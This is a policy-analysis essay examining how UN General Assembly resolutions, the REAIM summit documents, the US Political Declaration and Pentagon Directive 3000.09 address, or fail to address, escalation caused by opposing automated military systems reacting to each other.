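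In October 2026 the First Committee approved a stronger text that calls for negotiations on rules. It received 163 votes in favour, one fewer than the committee gave the first resolution in 2023, which is a decent result for the sponsors because they were now asking for much more. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The two largest nuclear powers therefore opposed even opening negotiations, whatever the talks might have produced on escalation.

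### The resolutions on military AI

The other series began in October 2024, when 22 countries, including the United States, submitted the draft that became resolution 79/239. This draft, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), covers decision-support software as well as weapons. Escalation again appears only in the preamble, in a list with an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict, and again without a cause. Later, however, the same paragraph attributes consequences for gender, race and age to bias in datasets and algorithms.

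The sponsors organised the draft around the "life cycle" of military AI, which they divide into 11 stages from pre-design to decommissioning. This is a sensible way to set out the duties of a state that builds or buys a system, but it covers only one military's system. The opponent's system has its own life cycle, and the two interact only in deployment and use, when neither owner can inspect both. State A could do conscientious work at all 11 stages and still field a battery that responds to every attack with a fifth more force than it received.

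The draft also asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The sponsors presumably wanted to avoid duplicating the GGE's work, but a diplomat who followed only one of the two series would miss part of the fight in the strait. A's batteries and B's loitering munitions belong to the series on autonomous weapons, while B's patrol drones, which only jammed and scattered, probably belong to the series on military AI.

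A year later the Assembly adopted a successor, resolution 80/58, which mainly added three days of informal talks in Geneva. The First Committee had approved it by 166 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States, which had sponsored the 2024 draft, opposed this one after a change of president.

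### AI in nuclear command and control

In 2025, Mexico and other states brought the First Committee a more specific text on nuclear command, control and communications systems (the sensors, networks and headquarters through which leaders learn of an attack and order a launch). In the text's first operative paragraph, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over these systems, including any that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated.

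"Demands" is a strong verb for a body that can only recommend. According to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025), the resolution reflects concern that technical problems with AI could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. That would be a single system failing, similar to the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

The remedy is broader than the worry, because requiring a person to decide on every nuclear launch would prevent two automated arsenals from firing at each other within seconds, whether a glitch started the exchange or both systems were working perfectly. In the two-system model, the rule would add a human pause to each round trip at the nuclear level. It would not affect the first minute in the strait, when all the weapons were conventional. The rule also doesn't specify what the person sees. A president with ten minutes and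 a screen full of machine-generated warnings may have only formal control.

This text attracted far less support than the others. The Arms Control Association gives the committee vote as 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, 51 fewer votes in favour than the general resolution on military AI received. (The James Martin Center's figures, 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, are probably from the later vote in the full Assembly.) The lower support may partly reflect states' reluctance to back a text that contains a real rule, but one vote is weak evidence for this, because nuclear weapons also divide states in ways that patrol drones do not.

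### What states told the Secretary-General

The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), which resolution 79/239 had requested, came out in June 2025. It reproduces replies from 31 states and the European Union, and 18 replies from other bodies, including the ICRC, UNIDIR, Microsoft and a dozen campaign and civil society groups. China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom replied by the April cut-off, but the United States did not.

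Most of the report summarizes what states wrote. In the summary, speed is both a chief advantage of AI and a danger, because faster operations leave less time for decisions. Its most important point about escalation is that AI could increase the risk of "misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation", either through the greater speed and scale of operations or "because of technical failures".

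That "or" improves on the resolutions because it allows that escalation might happen when nothing has malfunctioned. But speed can cause escalation in two ways, and the summary does not distinguish them. Suppose A uses AI to find and strike 40 targets in an hour, a job that used to take a week. B's leaders, who have no automated weapons, might take this for the start of an invasion and order a large counterattack by telephone. A's speed would have caused the escalation, even though no systems had reacted to each other. In the strait, by contrast, both sides replied to each other quickly. The two cases would need different remedies, since A could prevent the first on its own by striking more slowly.

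Elsewhere the summary focuses mostly on single systems. Its list of technological risks includes malfunction, design flaws, poisoned data, errors in target selection and "unintended behaviour, diverging from design parameters". The matching list of principles calls for operational boundaries that prevent unintended behaviour. The weapons in the strait never diverged from their design parameters, and they could have stayed within such boundaries throughout. States' priorities for further dialogue include legal compliance, data governance, regional talks and confidence-building measures, but not escalation.

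In his own conclusions, the Secretary-General puts human responsibility and accountability first among the challenges and urges nuclear-armed states to agree that humans will make any decision on nuclear use. He also encourages states to consider regional and subregional confidence-building measures. He does not use the word "escalation" in these conclusions, although he had just summarised states' concerns about it.

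Some of the replies were narrower than the summary. Argentina worried about a lower threshold for force and less time for human decisions, but also warned against "premature" regulation. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, warned in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that competition between states would push AI into complex settings for which it was unsuited, harming civilians. This falls under misuse, one of the four causes of harm.

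Pakistan came much closer to addressing how opposing systems interact. It wrote that warfare at "machine speed" leaves less opportunity for crisis mitigation and diplomacy, and that automating responses in volatile regions could worsen the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces. Entanglement means the two kinds of force share radars, communications or missiles, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Pakistan discussed malfunction separately, under technical risks, where it described conflicts that might start because an early-warning system broke down or someone manipulated it. This separation suggests that its officials saw machine-speed escalation as a problem in its own right.

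Even so, they never quite described two automated systems reacting to each other. Neither does a statement to the First Committee by Pakistan (2024). (The date is probably a mistake, since the heading is for the 2025 session.) The delegate said that one nuclear-armed state had already used autonomous loitering munitions and fast missiles against another, and asked how an "AI-driven command system" would react on detecting such a missile. The delegate didn't ask how the attacker's system would react in turn, which is the other half of the flash-war scenario.

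Pakistan also proposed measures for the Conference on Disarmament to negotiate. States would keep human judgment in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and would not use AI to target or feed false data to one another's nuclear command systems. They would also restrain the deployment and use of AI capabilities that can initiate pre-emptive strikes. The last measure could satisfy the third question, because limiting what one side's machines may do first changes what the other side's machines have to respond to. It would need a lot of work, starting with a definition of which capabilities it covers. Pakistan framed these measures around nuclear risk, so they might not cover a conflict between two states without nuclear weapons.

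Pakistan is not a neutral party, since it has a larger, nuclear-armed neighbour and would benefit from restraints on pre-emptive strikes. Its officials have thought about the problem for the same reason. They have less time to decide than officials in Washington because the (potential) adversary is next door rather than across an ocean.

### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

The informal talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first of their kind under UN auspices. The United States did not attend.

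The agenda, published as UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), had 13 sessions. Three of them took up a quarter of the 18 scheduled hours and covered the life cycle from pre-design to decommissioning. No session was about how opposing militaries' systems might affect each other. One guiding question for the session on current trends repeated almost word for word the 2024 draft's list of risks: an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and escalation.

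On the second morning, in the session on deployment and use, the organisers asked a better question, which was how the international community could stop AI tools from accidentally speeding up escalation or leaving fewer chances to calm a crisis. It was the last of five questions in a 90-minute session, after questions on human control, the role of operators, principles for use and supervision. The two introductory speakers were a legal adviser from the ICRC and Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations.

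The subject could also have come up the day before, when delegates discussed design and testing. The organisers asked which safeguards could stop design choices from having unforeseen consequences for international peace and security, and what the limits of current testing were. An engineer could have used either question to explain why A's battery passes every trial on its own test range and then enters an escalating exchange with B's drones.

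It is doubtful that anyone did. According to Klare, many participants said that military AI raises the risk of unintended escalation by speeding up combat decisions and making errors and malfunctions more likely. The Secretary-General's summary a year earlier listed the same two causes. Some participants also warned about AI in nuclear command and control. NDTV reported that India's ambassador focused on accountability, which he said "cannot be transferred to machines".

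Participants discussed remedies including a binding ban on AI in targeting, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. The ban might not cover an older air-defence battery that runs on fixed rules rather than AI. The pledge would not have applied to the opening shots in the strait, which brought down two drones. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and participants reached no consensus on any of the remedies, though they largely agreed that more consultations would be useful.

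Resolution 80/58 asks the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) to give the First Committee a written factual summary of the exchanges, according to UNODA. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the exchanges could grow into a single, more permanent forum for military AI, though they expect the great powers' reluctance to make that difficult. A single forum would end the split between the Assembly's two series.

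### More security language, but no rule

The Assembly does better than the GGE on the first of the three questions, since both the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons and the 2024 draft on military AI mention escalation. On the second, neither names interaction between opposing systems as a cause. The Secretary-General's summary mentions speed, which is necessary for a flash war but doesn't require a second automated system. The demand for human control over nuclear command partly meets the third, because it would slow an exchange at the nuclear level, although the stated worry was technical failure. There is no comparable demand for conventional weapons.

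A wider mandate therefore produced more security language, as Blanchard and Goussac's account of the forums would suggest. It's less obvious why the language went no further. Ignorance is a poor explanation, because Sharkey and Altmann had been making the point about opposing machines for years, and ICRAC, the group they helped to found, sent the Secretary-General a reply in 2025.

The Assembly's drafting process is probably a better explanation. Sponsors want as many votes as possible, and a list of dangers without causes gives nobody a reason to object. Once a list has passed, its wording is also the safest to reuse, which is how four nouns from a 2024 preamble became a discussion question in 2026. Drafters never had to ask what would cause the escalation. They would have had to ask if they were writing a rule, because a limit on automatic replies and a standard for testing sensors address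 different causes.

The division of work between forums made machine-speed escalation easier to avoid. On autonomous weapons, the General Assembly defers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where the talks are about international humanitarian law. On military AI, it asked for views on everything except autonomous weapons. Pakistan's plan would have the Conference on Disarmament take up escalation and leave humanitarian law to the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts. This would divide the work clearly, but the Conference's members have acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" there.

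Opposition from the major powers accounts for the lack of a binding rule, but it does not fully explain the lack of a mechanism. The United States was a sponsor of the 2024 draft that began the military AI series, and that draft had no mechanism either. The Assembly could also have taken a modest step without the United States or Russia, such as asking the Secretary-General to collect views on how states test automated defences against an opponent that reacts. States could answer without revealing how their weapons respond, and the replies would show which militaries had thought about such testing.

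By October 2026 the United States had distanced itself further. PressAfrik reported that in the First Committee's debate, the United States said the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain, while the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control. Supporters of international rules were by then looking ahead to the next REAIM summit, where no state has a veto or has to vote.

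## The three summits on responsible military AI

The REAIM summits have no vetoes or votes, and no treaty ties them to humanitarian law. Their scope covers electronic warfare, cyber operations and decision-support software as well as weapons, so it includes the patrol drones in the strait. They therefore look like a promising place to deal with escalation between opposing systems. But the hosts want many endorsements, so, like the General Assembly's sponsors, they have reason to leave out anything that might put a government off.

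### The Hague, 2023: a worry without a proposal

The 2023 REAIM Call to Action opens with a list of worldwide concerns about military AI, including unreliable systems, the role of people, unclear liability, unintended consequences and "unintended escalation within the spectrum of armed force". Because unreliability and escalation are separate items, a reader could infer that even reliable systems might escalate a conflict, though the list gives no causes.

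None of the 25 points that follow deals specifically with escalation. The closest is point 12, which calls for safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This wording evidently acknowledges that a human supervisor can be too slow, but the text does not propose that the machines wait for the supervisor.

Point 8 concerns competition between militaries. A state that adopts AI late may be at a disadvantage, while one that adopts it early, without enough testing, may cause "inadvertent harm". This fairly describes the pressure that leads militaries to hand decisions to machines. The drafters proposed that states exchange lessons on reducing risk, which is useful but does not remove the pressure, because the pressure comes from what a rival might be doing.

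Most of the other points ask governments to write national strategies, share good practice and support research. The drafters singled out "human machine teaming", meaning how soldiers work with their own machines, as a research priority, but didn't call for research on how two militaries' machines might interact. Still, it would be harsh to expect much more from a first meeting that had "myth busting" among its stated aims and at which the United States was also launching its Political Declaration.

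### Seoul, 2024: four origins of risk

The Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit, REAIM (2024), is more analytical. According to its third paragraph, the risks of military AI may originate from:

- design flaws
- unintended consequences, including those of biased data and algorithms
- misuse or malicious use
- the way AI applications interact with "the complex dynamics of global and regional conflicts and stability"

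An arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict come straight after the item on interaction.

This list closely matches the four causes of harm in the strait. Design flaws and biased data are roughly forms of malfunction, misuse appears by name, and malicious use includes deception. The fourth cause, mutual reaction, corresponds to the remaining item, interaction. By listing interaction separately, the drafters accepted that an AI system could cause trouble between states even if nobody had built it badly or abused it. Of the UN texts discussed so far, only the Secretary-General's goes that far, by putting "or" between speed and technical failure, and it came nine months later.

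The Blueprint still doesn't name systems reacting to one another. It describes an AI application interacting with a political situation, which includes cases where only one side has military AI. For example, a general's software might recommend calling up reserves during a tense week, and a neighbouring state with no military AI might then call up its own. The wording also covers the fight in the strait, because State B's drones are part of the regional conflict that State A's battery has to deal with. But it is broad enough to cover almost anything else that could happen between two hostile states if at least one uses military AI.

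The sentence is also grammatically ambiguous. "Including risks of" most naturally refers to interaction with conflicts, but it could refer to the risks mentioned at the start of the sentence. On the second reading, the drafters would have given no particular cause for escalation, which could then come from a design flaw, for example.

The REAIM Blueprint's later treatment of each origin better indicates what they had in mind. For flaws and bias, paragraph 9 requires safeguards against malfunctions and unintended consequences. For misuse, paragraph 6 calls for security measures to keep AI away from irresponsible actors. No paragraph is devoted to interaction. The closest is paragraph 11, which encourages "trust and confidence building measures and appropriate risk reduction measures" alongside legal reviews but gives no examples. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, therefore overstated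 the document's detail when he told reporters that it laid out how states could take such measures (TRT World, *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others in Seoul*).

Paragraph 5 is firmer, calling for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" is valuable because it includes the warning a president receives as well as the order he gives. But like the Assembly's later demand, the paragraph covers only nuclear weapons.

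South Korean officials said in Seoul that they planned to take military AI to the General Assembly the next month on the basis of the Blueprint. The Netherlands and South Korea then sponsored the 2024 draft resolution there. Its preamble lists the same four dangers as the Blueprint, from the arms race to the lower threshold for conflict, but omits the clause on where they might come from. That clause included the item on interaction, which was the closest an agreed text had come to naming the cause of a flash war. A state may have objected to the clause, or someone may just have been shortening a long sentence.

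### A Coruña, 2026: a remedy without a cause

The 2026 REAIM text, *Pathways to Action*, does not repeat the clause. Its first paragraph calls for a better shared understanding of risks "throughout the life cycles" of military AI, including "miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation". It now lists escalation alongside bias, as if escalation were another product defect. "Loss of control" is also unclear. It could mean that an operator can't switch off a weapon or that two governments can't stop an exchange of fire.

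Paragraph 14 looks more promising because it asks states to consider risk assessments before they use an AI system, and to recognise potential risks around "unanticipated, emergent behaviours". Engineers call a behaviour emergent when a whole system shows it but none of its parts does, as with a traffic jam. The spiral in the two-system model is emergent in this sense, because neither side's system escalates on the test range.

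Machine-learning researchers also use the word for abilities that a single model picks up without anyone having programmed them. The drafters probably meant it in this sense, because they paired emergent behaviours with explainability, which is a property of one model, and put the paragraph under recommendations for the national level, where each state examines its own equipment. But they also recommend updating assessments as "threat landscapes evolve", and a neighbour's new drones are part of that landscape. If A is conscientious, its engineers could therefore test their battery against a simulation of those drones, though they would also comply by checking the battery alone.

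The measures that matter most for escalation are in paragraph 23, under recommendations for the international level. States should take voluntary confidence-building measures to reduce the risks of "misunderstanding, miscalculation, and unintended escalation". The paragraph gives four examples:

- sharing information on national policies, oversight and methods of legal review
- joint seminars, workshops and table-top exercises, in which officers talk through an imaginary crisis
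- visits to facilities
- "considering crisis-communication arrangements"

This kind of remedy suits an interaction effect because it involves both sides. The drafters may not have had opposing machines in mind, since A could also use a line to B after an ordinary malfunction, to explain that the missile was a mistake. Still, no earlier agreed text on autonomous weapons or military AI had tied a specific measure between rivals to the risk of escalation.

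The measure commits states to very little. They may act "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate", and the text only has them consider crisis communication, so a government could consider it, decide against it and still comply. Crisis communication would not stop a spiral that takes 26 seconds, though it might help leaders keep the skirmish from becoming a war. The other examples are weaker still. B would learn as little about A's battery from shared methods of legal review as from the exchanges that the United States later proposed in Geneva. Rivals could learn a good deal from joint table-top exercises if each team announced what its systems would do automatically at every step. Exercises among allies are much easier to arrange, but the participants would mostly learn things they already know.

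Two other paragraphs of the 2026 REAIM text could help with machine-speed escalation, though that isn't their purpose. Paragraph 18 calls for audit trails and incident reporting, and paragraph 20 suggests digital forensics and after-action reviews. The December 2025 Geneva draft limits incident reporting to suspected violations of humanitarian law, but the REAIM text has no such limit, so its reporting could also cover a clash in which every shot was lawful. However, nothing in the text calls on one side to show its records to the other.

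Paragraph 11 names artificial superintelligence as an advance that might outpace testing methods. This is a little odd, because the document does not mention two air-defence systems of the kind navies have had for decades.

Put to the three questions, the summit texts come out as follows:

| Question | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name escalation? | Yes, in the introduction | Yes, in paragraph 3 | Yes, in paragraphs 1 and 23 |
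| Does it name interaction between opposing systems as a cause? | No | No, but it names interaction between AI and conflicts | No |
| Does it contain a measure aimed at that cause? | No | No, only general encouragement of confidence-building | In part, through crisis communication that states may consider |

The Seoul summit produced the better account of the cause and the A Coruña summit the better remedy, but no document contains both. This matters for how officials would set up a crisis line. If they meant it to clear up misunderstandings, they would naturally connect two ministries, but if they were concerned about the systems reacting to each other, they would want to connect the officers who can stop the batteries.

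### What the Global Commission wrote about interacting systems

Between the second and third summits, the Global Commission on REAIM published its main report. The Dutch government had launched the commission in 2023 to advise states, militaries and companies. Its members knew the argument about flash wars. They included Michael Horowitz, who had written *When Speed Kills* and sat on the drafting committee, and Kenneth Payne, who later ran the nuclear wargames between language models.

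GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) uses four criteria to decide which military uses of AI need the most attention. One of them, "systems-of-systems dynamics", applies directly to the strait. When AI-enabled systems interact across activities and levels of command, failures or unintended behaviours can cascade, so rules must also account for "how systems function collectively". This is very close to the conclusion that certifying one system doesn't certify how two systems will behave together.

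However, the systems they had in mind seem to belong to one military. In their example, intelligence and surveillance data feeds into command systems, so an error in the data spreads to those systems. The criterion would cover one link in the hypothetical fight, when A's anti-ship battery lost contact with the air-defence battery and treated this as an invasion. It would not obviously cover the link between A's battery and B's drones. The cascade they describe also begins with a failure or unintended behaviour, but the exchange in the strait did not.

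The commissioners did consider the opponent in their section on peace and security, where they warned that AI could compress the time for decisions and obscure what each side intends, which might lead to misjudged signals, miscalculation or "inadvertent escalation". Compressed time and misread signals are two of the main elements of a flash war. But the footnote to that warning refers readers to a list of common faults in machine-learning models, such as fabricated outputs, bias, brittleness and vulnerability to manipulation. A reader who follows it will conclude that escalation comes from models that don't work properly. When the commissioners discussed opponents in connection with technical risk, they described deception, in which an opponent disrupts or misleads an AI system.

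GC REAIM did consider how a crisis could escalate without a malfunction. If AI speeds up operations, a nuclear power may fear losing its arsenal in a rapid strike and feel pressure to use it first. This argument is sound and old, but it concerns leaders who fear machines and still make the decision themselves. The commission also pointed out that AI could calm a crisis by giving earlier warning of an attack or by quickly translating messages between governments. Earlier warning gives leaders more time to decide, provided that neither side has already set its weapons to respond automatically.

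The 2026 summit text takes note of the report, and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, checks which of the five core recommendations states took up:

| Core recommendation of the Global Commission | In the 2026 text? | Could a state do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Base military AI on ethical principles and international law | Yes | Yes |
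| Agree, in binding form, that humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | No | Only by a national declaration |
| Adopt national policies on human responsibility, training and testing | Yes | Yes |
| Set up a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society | No | No |
| Create a central network of experts | No | No |

RSIS is slightly strict about the expert network, since the summit text does mention knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts. Still, states accepted the two recommendations that each can carry out at home, much as the GGE's members had done in 2019. Relying on measures that states take alone is harmless for sensors and training, but almost by definition it leaves out escalation between opposing systems.

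RSIS finds the nuclear omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals, and notes that all of them opposed or abstained on the Assembly's 2025 resolution on the subject. This explains why the summit produced no binding commitment, but not why the subject was left out entirely, since the United States had endorsed a non-binding paragraph on it in Seoul. The American and Chinese presidents had also agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a sentence repeating that would have been uncontroversial by the standards of this field.

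### What ministers and speakers meant by speed

Some speakers at the summits separated escalation from technical failure. *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (Cho, 2024), the South Korean foreign minister's speech at the end of the Seoul summit, lists "unintended escalation during conflict" first, followed by failures caused by bias and systems that do not act as people intend. Cho did not explain how such escalation would happen, and "during conflict" suggests that he was thinking of a war that grows rather than one that starts. Someone in the summit's 47 break-out sessions probably described two automated systems setting each other off, but neither the minister's summary nor the Blueprint includes such a description.

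Speed was a prominent theme at A Coruña, but in the sense of how fast AI is developed and bought. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026), an essay on the summit, describes an opening panel on how quickly companies develop AI and how slowly militaries buy it. One suggestion was to shorten procurement. The essay argues that this would be short-sighted, because procurement is slow partly so that engineers can check whether a system is safe and works. This objection is even stronger for interactions between opposing systems, because a hurried buyer is likely to skip tests against simulated opponents that react.

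Brekelmans came closer to the strategic problem in a Reuters interview carried in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). He said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while adversaries go ahead. He added that Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use. This dilemma concerns what governments buy over several years. It is the first step in the flash-war argument, but he did not go on to discuss what happens when the two sides' AI systems interact.

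Much of the remaining programme concerned responsibility within one organisation. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Summit 2026 Tentative program* (2026) lists a plenary on ethics, responsibility and public perception on the second day, followed by talks on strengthening capacities. The day before the summit, HCSS (2026), the Hague think tank that serves as the Global Commission's secretariat, held a workshop on a chart that shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed at each stage of a system's life. Such a chart could identify who at A's defence ministry approved the battery's settings, but it does not include B.

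HCSS also describes a closed-door roundtable on technical cooperation, with officials from France, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia. These countries can talk frankly about their weapons because they don't expect to fight one another. Such talks can help them work out how to test automated defences, but are of little use for finding out how an adversary's defences respond.

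### Who endorsed the texts

The Global Commission counts 58 states that have endorsed the Call to Action and 63 that have endorsed the Blueprint. According to news reports from Seoul, about 60 states had endorsed the Blueprint when the summit closed on 10 September 2024, while roughly 30 other governments, including China's, had sent representatives but not endorsed it.

Published counts of the states endorsing the A Coruña text range from 35 to 45, mainly because states kept joining. When the summit closed on 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending had endorsed it (41 percent, though Reuters reported "around a third"). Just Security counted 39, and RSIS counted 40 on 26 February. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), an undated list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names.

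ABC Color's *Más de 30 Estados firman un manifiesto* (2026) lists the original 35 states. Eleven more had joined by the time of the ministry's list: Albania, Australia, Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Ecuador, Japan, Kenya, Malta, Senegal and Slovenia. Costa Rica is missing from the ministry's list. It may have withdrawn, or one of the lists may contain a mistake. Even the highest figure is 18 below Seoul's.

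The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not endorse the document. The United States had endorsed both the 2023 Call to Action and the Blueprint, and China had endorsed only the Call to Action, so this was the first REAIM document that neither country endorsed. According to Just Security, no government has officially explained its decision. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS adds that the hosts had planned the summit for late 2025 and that some momentum was lost in the delay.

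Just Security also partly attributes the absences to the more detailed text. This may be true of some smaller states, but it is a weak explanation for the absence of China and the United States, the two largest military powers. China had already declined to endorse the much vaguer Blueprint, and the United States had opposed the Assembly's resolution on military AI months before the summit. Even in the more detailed text, the paragraph that comes closest to restraining rivals in a crisis is only a request that they consider talking to each other.

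The low number of endorsements need not matter much for most of the text, since a state that trains its operators properly benefits whether or not its neighbour does the same. But crisis communication needs both parties to a dispute, and the 45 endorsers include few such pairs. Pakistan, Ukraine and South Korea endorsed the text, but India, Russia and North Korea did not. The most obvious rivals that both endorsed it are Greece and Türkiye, NATO allies that have argued over the Aegean for decades.

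## The US-led Political Declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration at the Hague summit in February 2023 without naming any other country that supported it. Unlike the organisers of the REAIM summits, its officials did not have to agree the wording with co-hosts, so they could include whatever they thought mattered. An American fact sheet on the revised version mentions escalation, so the issue evidently mattered to them, but the word does not appear in the version that other states endorsed that November.

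### From twelve measures to ten

The February version had 12 measures, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists. The November version, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten, lettered A to J. The drafters turned a measure on further talks into a separate pledge and dropped the measure on nuclear weapons altogether. They also reworded several others:

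| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on their use | Nothing |
| People who develop and use military AI | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Safeguards | Every system should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and states should be able to deactivate it | "Appropriate safeguards" against failures, with these two abilities as examples |
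| Auditing | Auditable methods, data and documentation | The same, but only a state's own defence personnel need access |
| Exports | States should discuss how to apply the measures to exports | Nothing |

The nuclear measure was the only one in either version that would have slowed an exchange between two sides even if nothing had malfunctioned. The Declaration contains no explanation for the cut. The United States probably hadn't changed its position, because it endorsed nearly the same sentence in Seoul ten months later. Perhaps the drafters thought it odd to ask for this promise from states without nuclear weapons, such as Malawi or San Marino, or wanted to avoid an argument with a nuclear-armed ally.

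### The strait under measures H, I and J

Under measure H, states give each military AI capability "explicit, well-defined uses" and design it to fulfil them. State A could comply easily. Its engineers would write that the battery defends a stretch of coast against aircraft, drones and missiles, which is what it did. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks 2023), a commentary by a Pentagon official who worked on the declaration and an Army lawyer, argues that a vaguely defined use makes unintended outcomes more likely. This is surely right for one system, but in the strait both sides' uses were narrow and clear, and neither definition had to mention how the other side's equipment would respond.

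Under measure I, states should test their systems rigorously within those uses. A's trial against a simulated enemy that always attacks at level 10 could satisfy this, unless A had defined the battery's use to include opponents that react. Steene and Jenks add that testing should be more rigorous where a failure would do more harm. A drone that fails to jam a radar hurts nobody, so B's patrol drones would get fairly light testing by that standard, even though they made A's battery fire by working properly.

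Measure J seems closest to a way of stopping escalation. It says states should have safeguards "to mitigate risks of failures", such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". These safeguards would not trigger if both systems behaved as intended. Suppose A builds a monitor that compares every reply with the battery's design and shuts the battery down if they differ. In the two-system model, every reply matches the design exactly, so neither A's monitor nor B's would find a discrepancy.

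### Could "unintended consequences" include an unwanted exchange of fire?

Measure J also mentions the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", which could include a war that nobody in the strait intended. Steene and Jenks give this broader reading some support. They write that unintended consequences may result from lawful conduct, which fits an exchange in which a lawyer might have approved every shot. They also apply the measure to capabilities unrelated to attacks, so it would cover B's jamming drones and a general's decision-support software as well as A's battery. Their example of a safeguard is a space rocket's automatic self-destruct system, which reacts much faster than a person at a screen, as a safeguard against a flash war would also need to do.

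The wording makes this reading less plausible, though, especially in the November version. In the February version, every system should have the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. In the November version, that ability is one example of a safeguard against failures, so the sentence most naturally excludes consequences that don't come from a failure. Steene and Jenks' support is also narrower than it first appears, because they refer to lawful conduct that was itself unintended. In the strait, the designers intended each response, and only the result was unwelcome. The rocket example also offers limited support, because the self-destruct system monitors only one rocket.

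A state that adopted the generous reading would need more than a malfunction detector. For example, it could add an alarm that makes the battery stop and ask for permission once incoming attacks have grown five times in a row. This alarm would never sound on the test range, because the simulated enemy doesn't change its attack. In the two-system model it would sound after ten seconds, at about six times the starting level. But a real enemy attacking in ever larger waves would also set it off, stopping the battery during a heavy attack, so commanders would have reason to dislike it. Measure J allows A to install such an alarm but doesn't require it.

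The Declaration therefore does worse than the summit texts on the three questions. It mentions neither escalation nor interaction between opposing systems, and its one relevant measure helps only if a state chooses to interpret it broadly.

Stop Killer Robots wanted a binding treaty, but a treaty made up of measures H, I and J would have the same gap. An official of the campaign called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an account published for the American Society of International Law. The Arms Control Association assessed the February text in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023).

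### The Pentagon directive behind the Declaration

The three measures come from the Pentagon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the Declaration. It reprints five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. Measures H and I follow the "Reliable" principle, and the February wording of measure J follows the "Governable" principle almost word for word. The department wrote these principles for its own engineers, so they address its own equipment.

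Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the original directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In both versions, failure includes an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The possible causes include jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy actions, so the drafters did consider the enemy, but only as someone who stops the weapon from working. When B's drones jammed A's radar, the battery worked as designed, so it did not fail in this sense.

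Most of the shots in the strait were clearly not "unintended engagements" as the directive defines them, because commanders had meant to target what they hit. The attack on B's ships is arguable. A's commanders had set the anti-ship battery to treat a lost link as an invasion, but none of them meant to attack a ship that day. A lawyer could reasonably call the attack an unintended engagement, but would still have to find a failure, because the directive's stated purpose is to minimise failures that could lead to such engagements.

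The directive handles testing better than the Declaration does. Since 2012 it has required weapons to "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", which ought to rule out a trial against an enemy that never changes its attack. The 2023 version adds that these adversaries take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". This suggests an enemy trying to defeat the weapon and, less obviously, one whose own weapons are responding to it.

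Another change, by contrast, made it easier for analysts to include behaviour that arises between two sides' systems. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required testers to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour resulting from the effects of complex environments on a system. The 2023 drafters kept this requirement but removed the reference to a cause.

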